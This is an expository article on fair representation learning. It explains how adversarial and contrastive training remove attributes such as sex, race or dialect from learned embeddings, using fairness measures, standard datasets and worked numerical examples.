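# Adversarial and contrastive methods for removing sensitive information from learned representations

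## Sensitive attributes, learned representations and measures of fairness

Machine-learning models that sort job applications, price loans or analyze X-rays usually turn each input into a vector, often a list of several hundred numbers, and compute the prediction from that. The part of the model that produces the vector is called the encoder, and the vector is called a representation, or embedding. Training adjusts the encoder until the vectors make the prediction easy, without anyone deciding in advance what each number should represent, so the vectors end up containing whatever information helps with the prediction.

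Learned representations often encode a person's sex, race or age. Researchers call a characteristic a sensitive (or protected) attribute if a decision should not improperly depend on it, and for more than a decade they have looked for ways to train encoders that leave such attributes out. Adversarial methods train a second network to predict the attribute from the representation, and train the encoder to make that network fail. Contrastive methods add a term to the training loss that pulls some pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart, choosing the pairs by group, class or type of bias. Whether either approach works depends a good deal on the measure used.

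### Why deleting the column is not enough

The simplest remedy is to delete the sex or race column before training. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that this fails because of "redundant encodings", other features from which one can predict the attribute. The usual example, also used in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024), is ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity in the United States. Even without a single strong proxy, dozens of features that each differ only slightly between men and women can together predict sex accurately.

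Sensitive information is harder to remove from text than from a table. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from online biographies, then trained a new classifier to predict gender from what remained. The classifier was right 68.2% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, compared with 50% for guessing. The scrubbing was arguably crude, since it left in words like "husband" and "mother".

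Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested much heavier scrubbing on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They first embedded the résumés, essays, transcripts and recommendation letters with a commercial text-embedding model from OpenAI. A linear model could predict the applicant's gender from these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, meaning that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of applications, one from a woman and one from a man, 99.6% of the time; guessing gives 50%. They then used language models to neutralise signals of gender in the documents, including names, pronouns, kinship terms, gendered job titles and membership of fraternities or sororities, but the AUC fell only to 81.2%.

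The same experiment shows why this matters. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers artificially raised men's scores by b points on average and lowered women's by the same amount, trained a model on the altered scores with gender left out of the inputs, and admitted the top 20% by predicted score. With the unredacted embeddings, the share of women admitted fell to practically zero at b = 2.5. (That is an enormous bias, a five-point gap when most applicants score between 10 and 17.) In their analysis, the bias that the model picks up from the altered scores is

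2b × (average change in the predicted probability that an applicant is male when a woman's application is rewritten as a man's).

They estimated the second factor at 91.2%, so about nine tenths of the injected gap passed into the predictions. The factor would be zero if the representation contained no information about gender, which is the basic argument for removing sensitive information from the representation itself.

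### Where the idea came from

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the approach. In its setup, an impartial party maps people to cleaned representations, and a vendor can build any classifier it likes but sees only those representations. Dwork and colleagues had proposed such a division of roles in 2011, but their scheme required an agreed measure of how similar any two people are and had no way to handle people outside the original data.

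The 2013 method assigns each person, with some probability, to each of K "prototypes", which are points in the same space as the data. The K probabilities are the representation. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z sums the absolute differences between the two groups' average probabilities of assignment to each prototype. L_x is the error in reconstructing the original data from the prototypes, and L_y is the error in predicting the label. The weights A_z, A_x and A_y set the trade-off between the three terms. L_z is an early example of a fairness regulariser, an extra term in the loss that penalises an unwanted property of the model.

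Zemel and colleagues also tested whether a learned representation could be used for a task it was not trained for. On census data, they learned a representation for predicting income, with gender as the sensitive attribute and age removed from the inputs, and then used it to predict age. Accuracy dropped by less than 7% compared with predicting from the raw inputs, while the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions shrank by more than 97%.

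Later work kept the trusted party and made its duties more explicit. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) splits the roles into a data producer who cleans the data, a data user who makes decisions from it, and a data regulator who receives fairness guarantees from the producer. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, proposed adversarial training for representations that go to third parties with unknown objectives. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warned that a recipient whose models are more powerful than those used in the cleaning may be able to recover the sensitive attribute.

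### Fair predictions and hidden attributes

Cerrato and colleagues distinguish two aims that much of this literature conflates. The first is fair allocation, which requires the final predictions to distribute loans, interviews or diagnoses properly between groups and can be checked by comparing the groups' rates. The second is an invariant representation, from which nobody can infer the sensitive attribute, and the test is to try to infer it. They argue that only the second aim gives fair representation learning an advantage of its own, because better-understood methods exist for fair allocation alone.

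A model can use sensitive information yet perform almost equally well across groups, and hiding an attribute does not necessarily equalise error rates. In the biographies data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found occupations where the classifier still gave weight to the word "women" but recognised men and women almost equally well. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, also stress that being able to predict an attribute from a representation does not prove that the model uses it.

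### Measures of fair prediction, on one table of counts

Consider a hypothetical lender that assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups. A positive outcome means the applicant repays the loan, and a positive prediction means the lender offers one.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets an offer (true positive) | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused (false negative) | 10 | 4 |
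| Would default, gets an offer (false positive) | 20 | 8 |
| Would default, refused (true negative) | 30 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. A denotes the group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction.

Demographic parity asks that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

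Here the lender makes offers to 60% of group 0 and 24% of group 1, a gap of 36 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to this measure. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched. And a lender who predicted every repayment correctly would fail it, because they would make offers to 50 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1.

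Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people with the same true outcome. It requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1 this is the true-positive rate, which is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 in group 0 and 16 of 20 in group 1). For y = 0 it is the false-positive rate, which is 40% in group 0 (20 of 50) and 10% in group 1 (8 of 80). Equalized odds therefore fails, but equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates, holds. People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, while people who would default are four times as likely to get one in group 0 as in group 1.

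Calibration by group requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) defines it by counts: among the people in one group who receive a given score, the scores should add up to the expected number of positives. With only two categories, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, this means that the share of positive predictions that are correct must match across groups, and so must the share of negative predictions that are correct. The lender's offers meet the first condition, since 40 of 60 recipients repay in group 0 and 16 of 24 in group 1, so a score of 2/3 would be right for both. Its refusals fail the second, since 10 of the 40 people refused in group 0 (25%) would have repaid, but only 4 of 76 in group 1 (about 5%). No single score for "refused" can be correct in both groups, so calibration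 fails.

Tasks with many classes need a summary figure, usually the root mean square of the per-class gaps in true-positive rate. The gap for a single class can also be informative. One of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers, trained on unscrubbed biographies, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier identified correctly, so a recruiter relying on it would have seen a smaller share of women than the data contained.

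### Leakage and invariance

None of these measures examines the model's internal representations. To find out what a representation reveals, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from the vectors. Leakage is how well the probe does compared with guessing. For instance, *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) fits a linear classifier on the training examples' representations and reports its accuracy on the test examples. With two groups of equal size, 50% accuracy would mean no detectable leakage. With unequal groups, the baseline is higher. If 80% of the people are men, a probe can be right 80% of the time without using the representations, by always answering "man".

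A low figure may reflect a weak probe, since a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find. Parikh and colleagues therefore train five probes: a logistic regression, a set of boosted decision trees and three small neural networks.

The ideal that leakage tries to measure comes in two versions. Let Z be the representation. Marginal invariance means that Z has the same distribution in every group:

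p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a, written Z ⊥ A.

Class-conditional invariance asks for the same thing only among people who share a true label:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every group a and label y, written Z ⊥ A | Y.

For the loan applicants, marginal invariance would make the vectors of group 0 as a whole indistinguishable from those of group 1. Class-conditional invariance would make the two groups' vectors indistinguishable among repayers and among defaulters, but the groups as wholes could still differ because half of group 0 repays and only a fifth of group 1 does. A probe for class-conditional invariance must therefore work within each label separately. When base rates are unequal, each kind of invariance is incompatible with some of the fairness measures above.

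### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. The oldest, Adult, holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, which Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker prepared and donated to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, usually with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset and found the income threshold a poor choice. So few women and Black people in the data earned above $50,000 that a standard model is more accurate for them than for everyone else. Methods that enforce demographic parity also lose much less accuracy at that threshold than at one near $25,000, so a method that loses little accuracy on Adult may lose more on other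 tasks.

Moji consists of English tweets labelled by sentiment (happy or sad) and by dialect (African American English or Standard American English), with dialect serving as a rough proxy for the author's race. Researchers deliberately skew the training set so that 40% is happy tweets in African American English, 40% is sad tweets in Standard American English, and each of the other two combinations makes up 10%. A model that predicted sentiment from dialect alone would get 80% of the training tweets right, but only 50% of a balanced test set.

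Bias in Bios, the dataset behind the surgeon figures, has 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. The task is to predict the occupation, and gender is the sensitive attribute. CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs with yes-or-no labels for traits such as smiling, hair colour and sex. These datasets remain in use. *KINDER* (November 2026), a paper on a kernel-based removal method, includes Moji, Bias in Bios and CelebA among its test datasets.

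The standard source for medical images is *CheXpert* (2019), which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Software extracted its labels for 14 observations from the radiologists' reports.

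## How adversarial training removes a sensitive attribute

The penalty Zemel and colleagues used in 2013 compared the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype. An encoder could minimize this fixed penalty while the groups still differed in ways that averages do not capture. Adversarial training replaces it with a second network, the adversary, which keeps learning as the representation changes.

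Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) developed the technique in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to make a classifier trained on labeled images of one kind, such as computer-generated pictures, work on unlabeled images of another kind, such as photographs. They trained the encoder until a second classifier could no longer tell which kind of image a vector came from. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness, with demographic groups in place of the two kinds of image. They credit a longer paper on the same technique, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), as their inspiration.

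### The objective

The basic design has three networks. The encoder turns an input into a representation z, the predictor computes the task label from z, and the adversary computes a probability for the sensitive attribute from z. If θ_e, θ_y and θ_a are their parameters, the objective is

min over θ_e, θ_y, max over θ_a: L_task(θ_e, θ_y) − λ·L_adv(θ_e, θ_a)

L_task is the error in predicting the label and L_adv is the adversary's error in predicting the attribute. Because L_adv has a minus sign, maximising over θ_a minimises the adversary's error, while the encoder's parameters change to increase it. The weight λ sets how much the adversarial term counts relative to the task term, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Edwards and Storkey note that without the task term, the encoder could give everyone the same vector, which would prevent any adversary from inferring the attribute but would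 be useless.

Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, work out what the second term measures. Suppose L_adv is the usual log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the adversary gives to the true attribute) and the adversary is the best one possible. Its average loss is then H(A | Z), the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once z is known. The mutual information between representation and attribute is

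I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

The data fix H(A), the entropy of the sensitive attribute, so raising the adversary's loss lowers the mutual information between the attribute and the representation. The mutual information reaches zero only under marginal invariance, when the representation has the same distribution for every value of the attribute. This assumes the best possible adversary. A real adversary has a higher loss than the best possible one, so the encoder appears to have removed more information than it has.

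### One training step

With step size μ, the three networks change as follows:

θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_task/∂θ_y

θ_a ← θ_a − μ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_a

θ_e ← θ_e − μ · (∂L_task/∂θ_e − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_e)

The first two lines are ordinary gradient descent. In the third, the encoder descends on the task loss but climbs on the adversary's loss.

There are two common ways to program this. Edwards and Storkey alternate: one batch of data updates the adversary while everything else stays fixed, and the next batch updates everything else while the adversary stays fixed. (Their printed pseudocode swaps the two sets of parameters on the left-hand side of the updates, so nobody should copy it literally.)

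Ganin and Lempitsky instead train the encoder and adversary in a single pass, with a gradient reversal layer between them. The layer leaves z unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient going to the encoder by −λ on the backward pass. The adversary's weights come after the layer, so they receive the normal gradient and the adversary still learns to predict the attribute. No mathematical function behaves this way, since one that returns its input unchanged has a derivative of 1, but the layer lets a standard optimiser train the whole network.

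Take a person whose representation is (1, 1) and whose true attribute is 1. The adversary is a logistic regression with weights (0, 2). Its score is 0×1 + 2×1 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the attribute is 1, and its loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. The gradient of that loss with respect to the representation is

(predicted − true) × weights = (0.88 − 1) × (0, 2) = (0, −0.24)

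Gradient descent subtracts the gradient. With a step size of 1 it would raise the second coordinate from 1 to 1.24, which makes the attribute easier to predict. Reversal with λ = 1 turns the gradient into (0, 0.24), so the second coordinate falls to 0.76 instead, and the adversary's prediction falls to 0.82. For a person at (1, −1) whose attribute is 0, the same calculation moves the second coordinate from −1 up to −0.76, so the two people move closer together. (In a real network the gradient continues back into the encoder's weights and does not edit z directly, so other people's vectors shift as well.)

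The adversary learns from the same example. The gradient for its weights is (0.88 − 1) × (1, 1), or (−0.12, −0.12), so the weights become (0.12, 2.12) and its prediction for the first person recovers to 0.85. It also starts to use the first coordinate, where its weight had been zero. While that weight was zero, the reversed gradient for the coordinate was also zero, so training would not have removed any information about the attribute from it.

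### Choosing the adversary's data and inputs

Edwards and Storkey's model has a fourth network, a decoder that reconstructs the input from the representation. The decoder keeps the representation useful for tasks other than the one it was trained for. Edwards and Storkey compared the model with Zemel and colleagues' method on the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on US hospital records of diabetes patients, where the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was race. They tested 100 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each of five data splits. The adversarial model achieved a significantly better combination of accuracy and demographic parity over most of the range of trade-offs.

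Training the adversary on everyone pushes the encoder towards marginal invariance and the predictions towards demographic parity. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* that the choice of people in the adversary's training data changes the fairness notion. If a lender trains the adversary only on applicants who would repay, the adversary penalises group differences only among repayers, and the encoder may still let the groups differ among defaulters. If the adversary cannot distinguish the two groups of repayers, both get offers at the same rate, which is equal opportunity.

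Beutel and colleagues tested this on the Adult income dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Without an adversary, their model was 82.3% accurate and had a demographic parity gap of 19.1 points. As predicted, training the adversary only on high earners did the most to equalise the rate of correct predictions between men and women among high earners, and training it only on low earners did the most to equalise that rate among low earners. Training it on equal numbers of high and low earners improved all the fairness measures.

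In most cases, the adversary also needed only 500 people with a known gender, 1.5% of the training set, to have a significant effect. This matters for organisations that know the race or sex of only a few of their users. The mix of men and women in the adversary's data mattered more than the number of people. The Adult dataset is about two-thirds male. Using equal numbers of men and women gave a much stronger effect and much less variation between repeated runs than keeping the original proportions, but it also reduced accuracy more.

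In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary the predictor's output, such as a probability of high income, instead of the representation. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, which itself gives information about the group whenever base rates differ. Among the hypothetical lender's 200 applicants, 50 of the 70 repayers belong to group 0 and 80 of the 130 defaulters to group 1, so an adversary can guess the group correctly 65% of the time from the label alone. Changing the predictor cannot reduce the information in the label, so training removes only the additional information about the group that the output provides.

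Zhang and colleagues also changed the update, because subtracting the adversary's gradient from the task gradient can produce a step that still helps the adversary. Suppose the task loss has gradient (1, 2), the adversary's loss has gradient (0, 1), and both have weight 1. The combined gradient is (1, 2) − (0, 1) = (1, 1), and a step against it decreases the second parameter, which lowers the adversary's loss. Their rule first removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, here (0, 2). The combined gradient is then (1, 2) − (0, 2) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), and a step against it raises the adversary's loss.

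On Adult, a logistic regression trained this way was 84.5% accurate, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training, and its error rates for men and women became nearly equal:

| | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences are not statistically significant. But almost all of the reduction in the false negative gap came from the model missing more high-earning men, and it found hardly any more high-earning women than before.

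### Matching the adversary's loss to the fairness measure

Madras and colleagues returned to an adversary that reads the representation, in a system they call LAFTR, and replaced the log loss with a score that corresponds to a fairness measure. For demographic parity the score is

1 − (average error in group 0 + average error in group 1)

where the error is the absolute difference between the adversary's output and the true attribute. A perfect adversary scores 1. One that always gives the same answer scores 0, however large the majority group is. Log loss lacks this property, and Madras and colleagues constructed an unbalanced dataset on which it misleads the adversary. Beutel and colleagues' balanced samples deal with much the same problem by changing the data.

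This score is useful because anyone's classifier can also serve as an adversary. The hypothetical lender makes offers to 60% of group 0 and 24% of group 1. An adversary that predicts "group 0" whenever there is an offer is right for 60% of group 0 and 76% of group 1. Its errors are therefore 0.40 and 0.24, and its score is 0.36, which equals the lender's demographic parity gap. The best adversary must score at least as high. If training brings the best adversary's score down to 0.05, no classifier that a third party builds on the representation can have a parity gap above 5 percentage points.

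For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and its score is 2, instead of 1, minus the sum of the errors for the four combinations of group and label. The lender's gap on this measure is 0.30 and comes entirely from defaulters. On the Adult dataset, training with the score that matched a given fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy when unfairness was low. Results elsewhere were mixed, which Madras and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

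"Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations" (LAFTR) also tested whether it matters that the adversary reads the representation. Using insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, the paper trained encoders with age (over or under 70) as the sensitive attribute. It then froze the encoders and trained ordinary classifiers on top for ten new tasks, such as predicting a claim for a particular condition. LAFTR gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of the ten, and on average its gap was about 20% smaller than that of a model trained directly on the raw data. An adversary that read only the output, similar to Zhang and colleagues', did no better on the new tasks than a simple fairness penalty on the predictions. This is expected, since such an adversary does not push the encoder to remove information that the original predictor ignores but a later one might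 use.

### Aiming for an unsure adversary

A weakness of the basic objective is that the adversary's loss is largest when it is confidently wrong, even if the representation still reveals the attribute. Suppose the encoder moved everyone with attribute 1 to a second coordinate of −1 and everyone with attribute 0 to +1. The adversary with weights (0, 2) would then give the true attribute a probability of only 0.12, for a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.69 if it answered 50% every time. But the two groups would be just as far apart as before, and the adversary could predict the attribute correctly by flipping the sign of its weight.

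Maximum-entropy training avoids this reward for overshooting. It trains the encoder to make the adversary's output uniform, so that the adversary assigns a probability of 50% to each of two groups, or 1% to each of a hundred. In the example, the second coordinate ideally becomes zero for everyone.

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) refines this for attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. An adversary can be unsure across thousands of people overall and still tell apart two who look alike. The paper's "focal entropy" objective therefore trains the encoder to make the adversary most uncertain among values that resemble each other. With 100 classes, of which 5 count as similar to the one in question, the formula sets a target probability of 19% for each of the five and about 0.05% for each of the others. The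 paper's text instead describes an even split between the two sets, which would give 10% and about 0.5%. The encoder also produces a second vector to absorb the private information, and users discard this vector after training.

Their first test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes that form 20 broader categories. The task was to predict the category while hiding the class. The results for the other published methods come from earlier papers:

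| | Category accuracy | Accuracy of a new classifier at finding the class |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising the adversary's error | 74% | 80% |
| Maximum entropy, earlier method | 71% | 16% |
| Maximum entropy, Klein and Nabi's version | 70% | 16% |
| Focal entropy | 82% | 16% |

Klein and Nabi give 1% as the ideal for the last column, but no model that predicts the category accurately could reach it. Each category contains five classes on average, so anyone who can identify the category 82% of the time can guess the class about 16% of the time. Focal entropy appears to hide nearly as much about the class as the task allows.

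On CelebA they tried to hide which of 10,177 celebrities a photograph shows while predicting traits such as smiling. Trait accuracy was 90% with both ordinary maximum entropy and focal entropy, but a new classifier identified the person 6.1% of the time with maximum entropy and 0.7% with focal entropy. A classifier with about twice the capacity raised the focal entropy figure only to 0.9%, which is still far above chance.

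The fairness results are less clear. On Adult, a new classifier predicted gender correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65 to 68% for the competing methods. Always answering "man" would be right about 67% of the time, so the ranking means little. In a separate comparison on CelebA, Adult and a set of face photographs labelled by age, focal entropy had the smallest equalized-odds gap on all three, at 2 to 5 points. Its demographic parity gaps were 13 to 16 points, and at least one competitor had a smaller gap on each dataset.

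### Several adversaries

A single adversary may find one trace of the attribute and overlook others. Using several at once sounds like a remedy, but if they learn from the same data they tend to find the same trace. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that grows when the hidden layers of any two adversaries overlap, which pushes them towards different evidence. They tested it on the Moji tweets, with dialect as the attribute. The figures are averages over ten runs, and the gap is the difference in true-positive rate between dialects:

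| | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 | 0.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Three adversaries with the diversity penalty | 74.5% | 8.4 | 1.8 |

Adding two more adversaries had little effect on its own. The diversity penalty cut the gap by about a third and halved the variation between runs. Using more than three adversaries did not help much. Adversarial training raised accuracy because a model that relies on dialect does badly on Moji's balanced test set.

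*Estimating and Improving Fairness with Adversarial Learning* (2021) describes a similar problem when one module is trained to detect bias and another to predict fairness. If the two have the same architecture, they can become copies of each other. To prevent this, the paper makes their gradients with respect to the representation perpendicular. Diverse adversaries are still used, and *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, includes a version with three adversaries.

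### Training without attribute labels

All these designs require the sensitive attribute to be known for at least some people. Yin, Wang and Ling (2025), in *MABR*, try to do without it. They attach a small classifier, a "bias detector", to every layer of a language model. Each detector uses that layer's vectors to predict whether the model will classify the text correctly, without being given the right answer or the task. They reason that if a detector can do this confidently, the text probably contains a simple cue that the model uses as a shortcut.

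After one epoch of ordinary training, the method marks a text as biased if a detector is confident about it or the model gets it wrong. Additional classifiers at each layer then learn to tell marked texts from unmarked ones, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the two indistinguishable.

With the language model BERT, the root-mean-square gap in true-positive rates on Moji fell from 24.3 to 13.7 points, and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. On Bias in Bios, the gap fell from 13.5 to 10.1 points and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. Most of the reduction on Bias in Bios came from using detectors at many layers, since the gap was 12.8 points when Yin and colleagues kept them at only one layer. R-LACE, which uses attribute labels to remove linear traces of the attribute from finished representations, reached a similar gap on Moji (14.0 points) at lower accuracy and had almost no effect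 on Bias in Bios.

These are good results for a method that does not use the attribute, though Yin and colleagues did not compare it with an adversary that does. The reasoning behind it is also open to doubt, because a text can be easy to classify for good reasons, and the method cannot separate an unfair shortcut from a useful one. Users also cannot choose which attribute to remove.

### Why training is unstable

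Ordinary training minimizes a fixed loss, but in adversarial training each network's updates change the other's loss, and the process may never converge. Zhang and colleagues proved that their method reaches the intended fairness measure if it converges, but the proof relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss that they say most neural networks do not satisfy. They found the method "hard to get right and often touchy", and it diverged quickly when the hyperparameters were poor.

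One difficulty is keeping the adversary at the right strength. Edwards and Storkey observed that an adversary that predicts too well gives the encoder weak gradients, while one that predicts too badly gives uninformative ones. In the worked example, weights of (0, 2) produced a gradient of 0.24. With weights of (0, 10), the adversary would predict the attribute with 99.995% confidence and the gradient would shrink to about 0.0005, so the encoder would receive almost no signal when the attribute was most obvious. An adversary that has learned nothing, with weights of (0, 0), would give a gradient of exactly zero. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, also lists vanishing gradients as a weakness of the gradient reversal approach.

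Outliers cause the opposite problem, a gradient that is too large. If a person at (1, 1) had attribute 0, the adversary with weights (0, 10) would misclassify them with high confidence, and the gradient would be about 10, some 20,000 times as large as for the correctly classified person. One such example can dominate a batch. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, describes the usual precaution of capping the size of the gradient from the adversary.

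The two networks may also learn at different speeds, which Klein and Nabi blame for incomplete removal in earlier methods. When the encoder is faster, it keeps responding to an adversary fitted to an old version of the representation. It may push the groups past each other, as in the example with the swapped coordinates, after which the adversary flips its weights and the encoder pushes them back. The losses then oscillate while the sensitive information remains in the representation. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes helped.

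The adversary's weight, λ, also needs careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues wanted equalized odds, but their models at first got stuck closer to demographic parity. The models improved when λ started small and grew with the square root of the number of steps. Han and colleagues found that increasing λ reduced bias only up to a point, and that very large values made the model more biased again.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, argue that defeating every possible attribute classifier is too hard to optimise for. They replace the adversary with a "critic" that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution of vectors into the other's. Unlike the gradient of a confident classifier, the gradient of this distance does not vanish when the groups are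 far apart. Their critic is linear, however, so it can measure only the distance between the two groups' averages.

Any adversary can miss information in a similar way, even when training converges. Suppose the second coordinate is always 0 in one group, and in the other is −1 for half the people and +1 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression trained on that coordinate would give it no weight, but a network that can square the coordinate would separate the groups perfectly. Training against the logistic regression would not push the encoder to remove this information, because the encoder's loss depends only on the adversary it is trained against. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a new linear classifier still identified the dialect from the final hidden layer 84.5% of the time after the model was trained against three diverse adversaries, compared with 85.6% after ordinary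 training. They attribute this partly to freezing the pretrained part of the encoder and training only two layers on top of it.

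## How contrastive losses mix demographic groups within a class

Contrastive losses compare the embeddings in a training batch directly, without an adversary. Their effect on a sensitive attribute depends on which pairs the loss pulls together and which it pushes apart, so they are not inherently fair.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Most of these methods modify a loss that Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020 for ordinary image classification. Each example in a batch takes a turn as the "anchor". The other examples with the anchor's label are its positives, and the rest are its negatives. The loss for anchor i is

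L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ over p in P(i) of log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ over q ≠ i of exp(z_i·z_q/τ) ]

Here P(i) is the set of positives and |P(i)| is its size. Training first scales every embedding z to length 1, so z_i·z_p is the cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for vectors pointing the same way to −1 for opposite ones. The exponential makes every term positive and gives large similarities extra weight. The denominator sums the terms for every other example in the batch, so the fraction is one positive's share of the total. The loss falls as the positives' shares grow. The temperature τ sets how strongly the nearest examples dominate the total.

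Suppose the task is to predict occupation, and a batch holds four biographies. The anchor is a female nurse, and the temperature is 0.5.

| | Similarity to the anchor | exp(similarity/0.5) | Share of the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse (positive) | 0.2 | 1.49 | 20% |
| Female surgeon (negative) | 0.8 | 4.95 | 67% |
| Male surgeon (negative) | 0 | 1.00 | 13% |

The loss is −log(1.49/7.44), or 1.61. Most of it comes from the female surgeon, whose embedding is close to the anchor's although she has a different occupation. Without her, the loss would be 0.51. The force pushing a negative away is its share of the denominator divided by the temperature, so training pushes the female surgeon away about five times as hard as the male surgeon (1.33 against 0.27). Her share would be 50% at a temperature of 1 and 99.7% at 0.1.

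In this batch, the ordinary loss already discourages encoding gender, because the only positive is a man and the nearest negative is a woman. Real batches are rarely like this. If most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, a female nurse's positives are mostly women and her negatives are mostly men, so gender helps to tell them apart.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, using several approximations, for data in which each class has its own majority group. With two classes and two groups, their proof requires the majority to outnumber the minority by more than four to one. To illustrate the effect, suppose the female nurse is in a batch with nine other female nurses, one male nurse, nine male surgeons and one female surgeon, and her similarity is 0.5 to every nurse and 0 to every surgeon. At a temperature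 of 0.5, the loss is 2.62. If the encoder begins to represent gender, so that her similarity to every woman rises by 0.1 and to every man falls by 0.1, the loss drops to 2.55. Gradient descent would therefore push the encoder towards representing gender.

When networks were trained on CelebA to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, the equalized-odds gap between men and women was 30.5 points with the supervised contrastive loss and 27.8 points with the usual log loss.

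### Flipping the sign of an attribute loss

In 2021 Shen and colleagues proposed computing the contrastive loss twice, once with positives that share the anchor's class and once with positives that share its sensitive attribute, and subtracting the second from the first:

L = α·L_task + β·(L_class − L_attribute)

L_task is the usual log loss for predicting the label. In the four-person batch, the female surgeon is the anchor's only positive by gender, so L_attribute = −log(4.95/7.44) = 0.41. The bracketed expression then equals 1.20.

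The bracket simplifies. Both losses have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves, for each anchor,

(average similarity to others of the same gender − average similarity to others of the same class) / τ

In the example this is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.20. The male surgeon no longer affects the result, and the temperature only rescales it. Summed over a batch, the gender part depends only on the length of each gender's average vector, and the class part only on the length of each class's average vector. Training shortens the gender averages and lengthens the class averages. Both are possible if nurses gather at one point, surgeons at the opposite point, and each occupation has equal numbers of men and women. But if 90% of the women are nurses, perfect clustering by occupation leaves the women's average with a length of 0.8, so the two goals conflict.

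Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, kept this as the "demographic parity" version and added one for equal opportunity. The new version computes the attribute loss separately within each class and averages the results:

L_eo = −(1/|Y|) · Σ over classes y of L_attribute(examples with label y only)

|Y| is the number of classes. This version lets women as a whole differ from men as a whole and mixes the genders only among nurses and among surgeons, which is the aim of class-conditional invariance.

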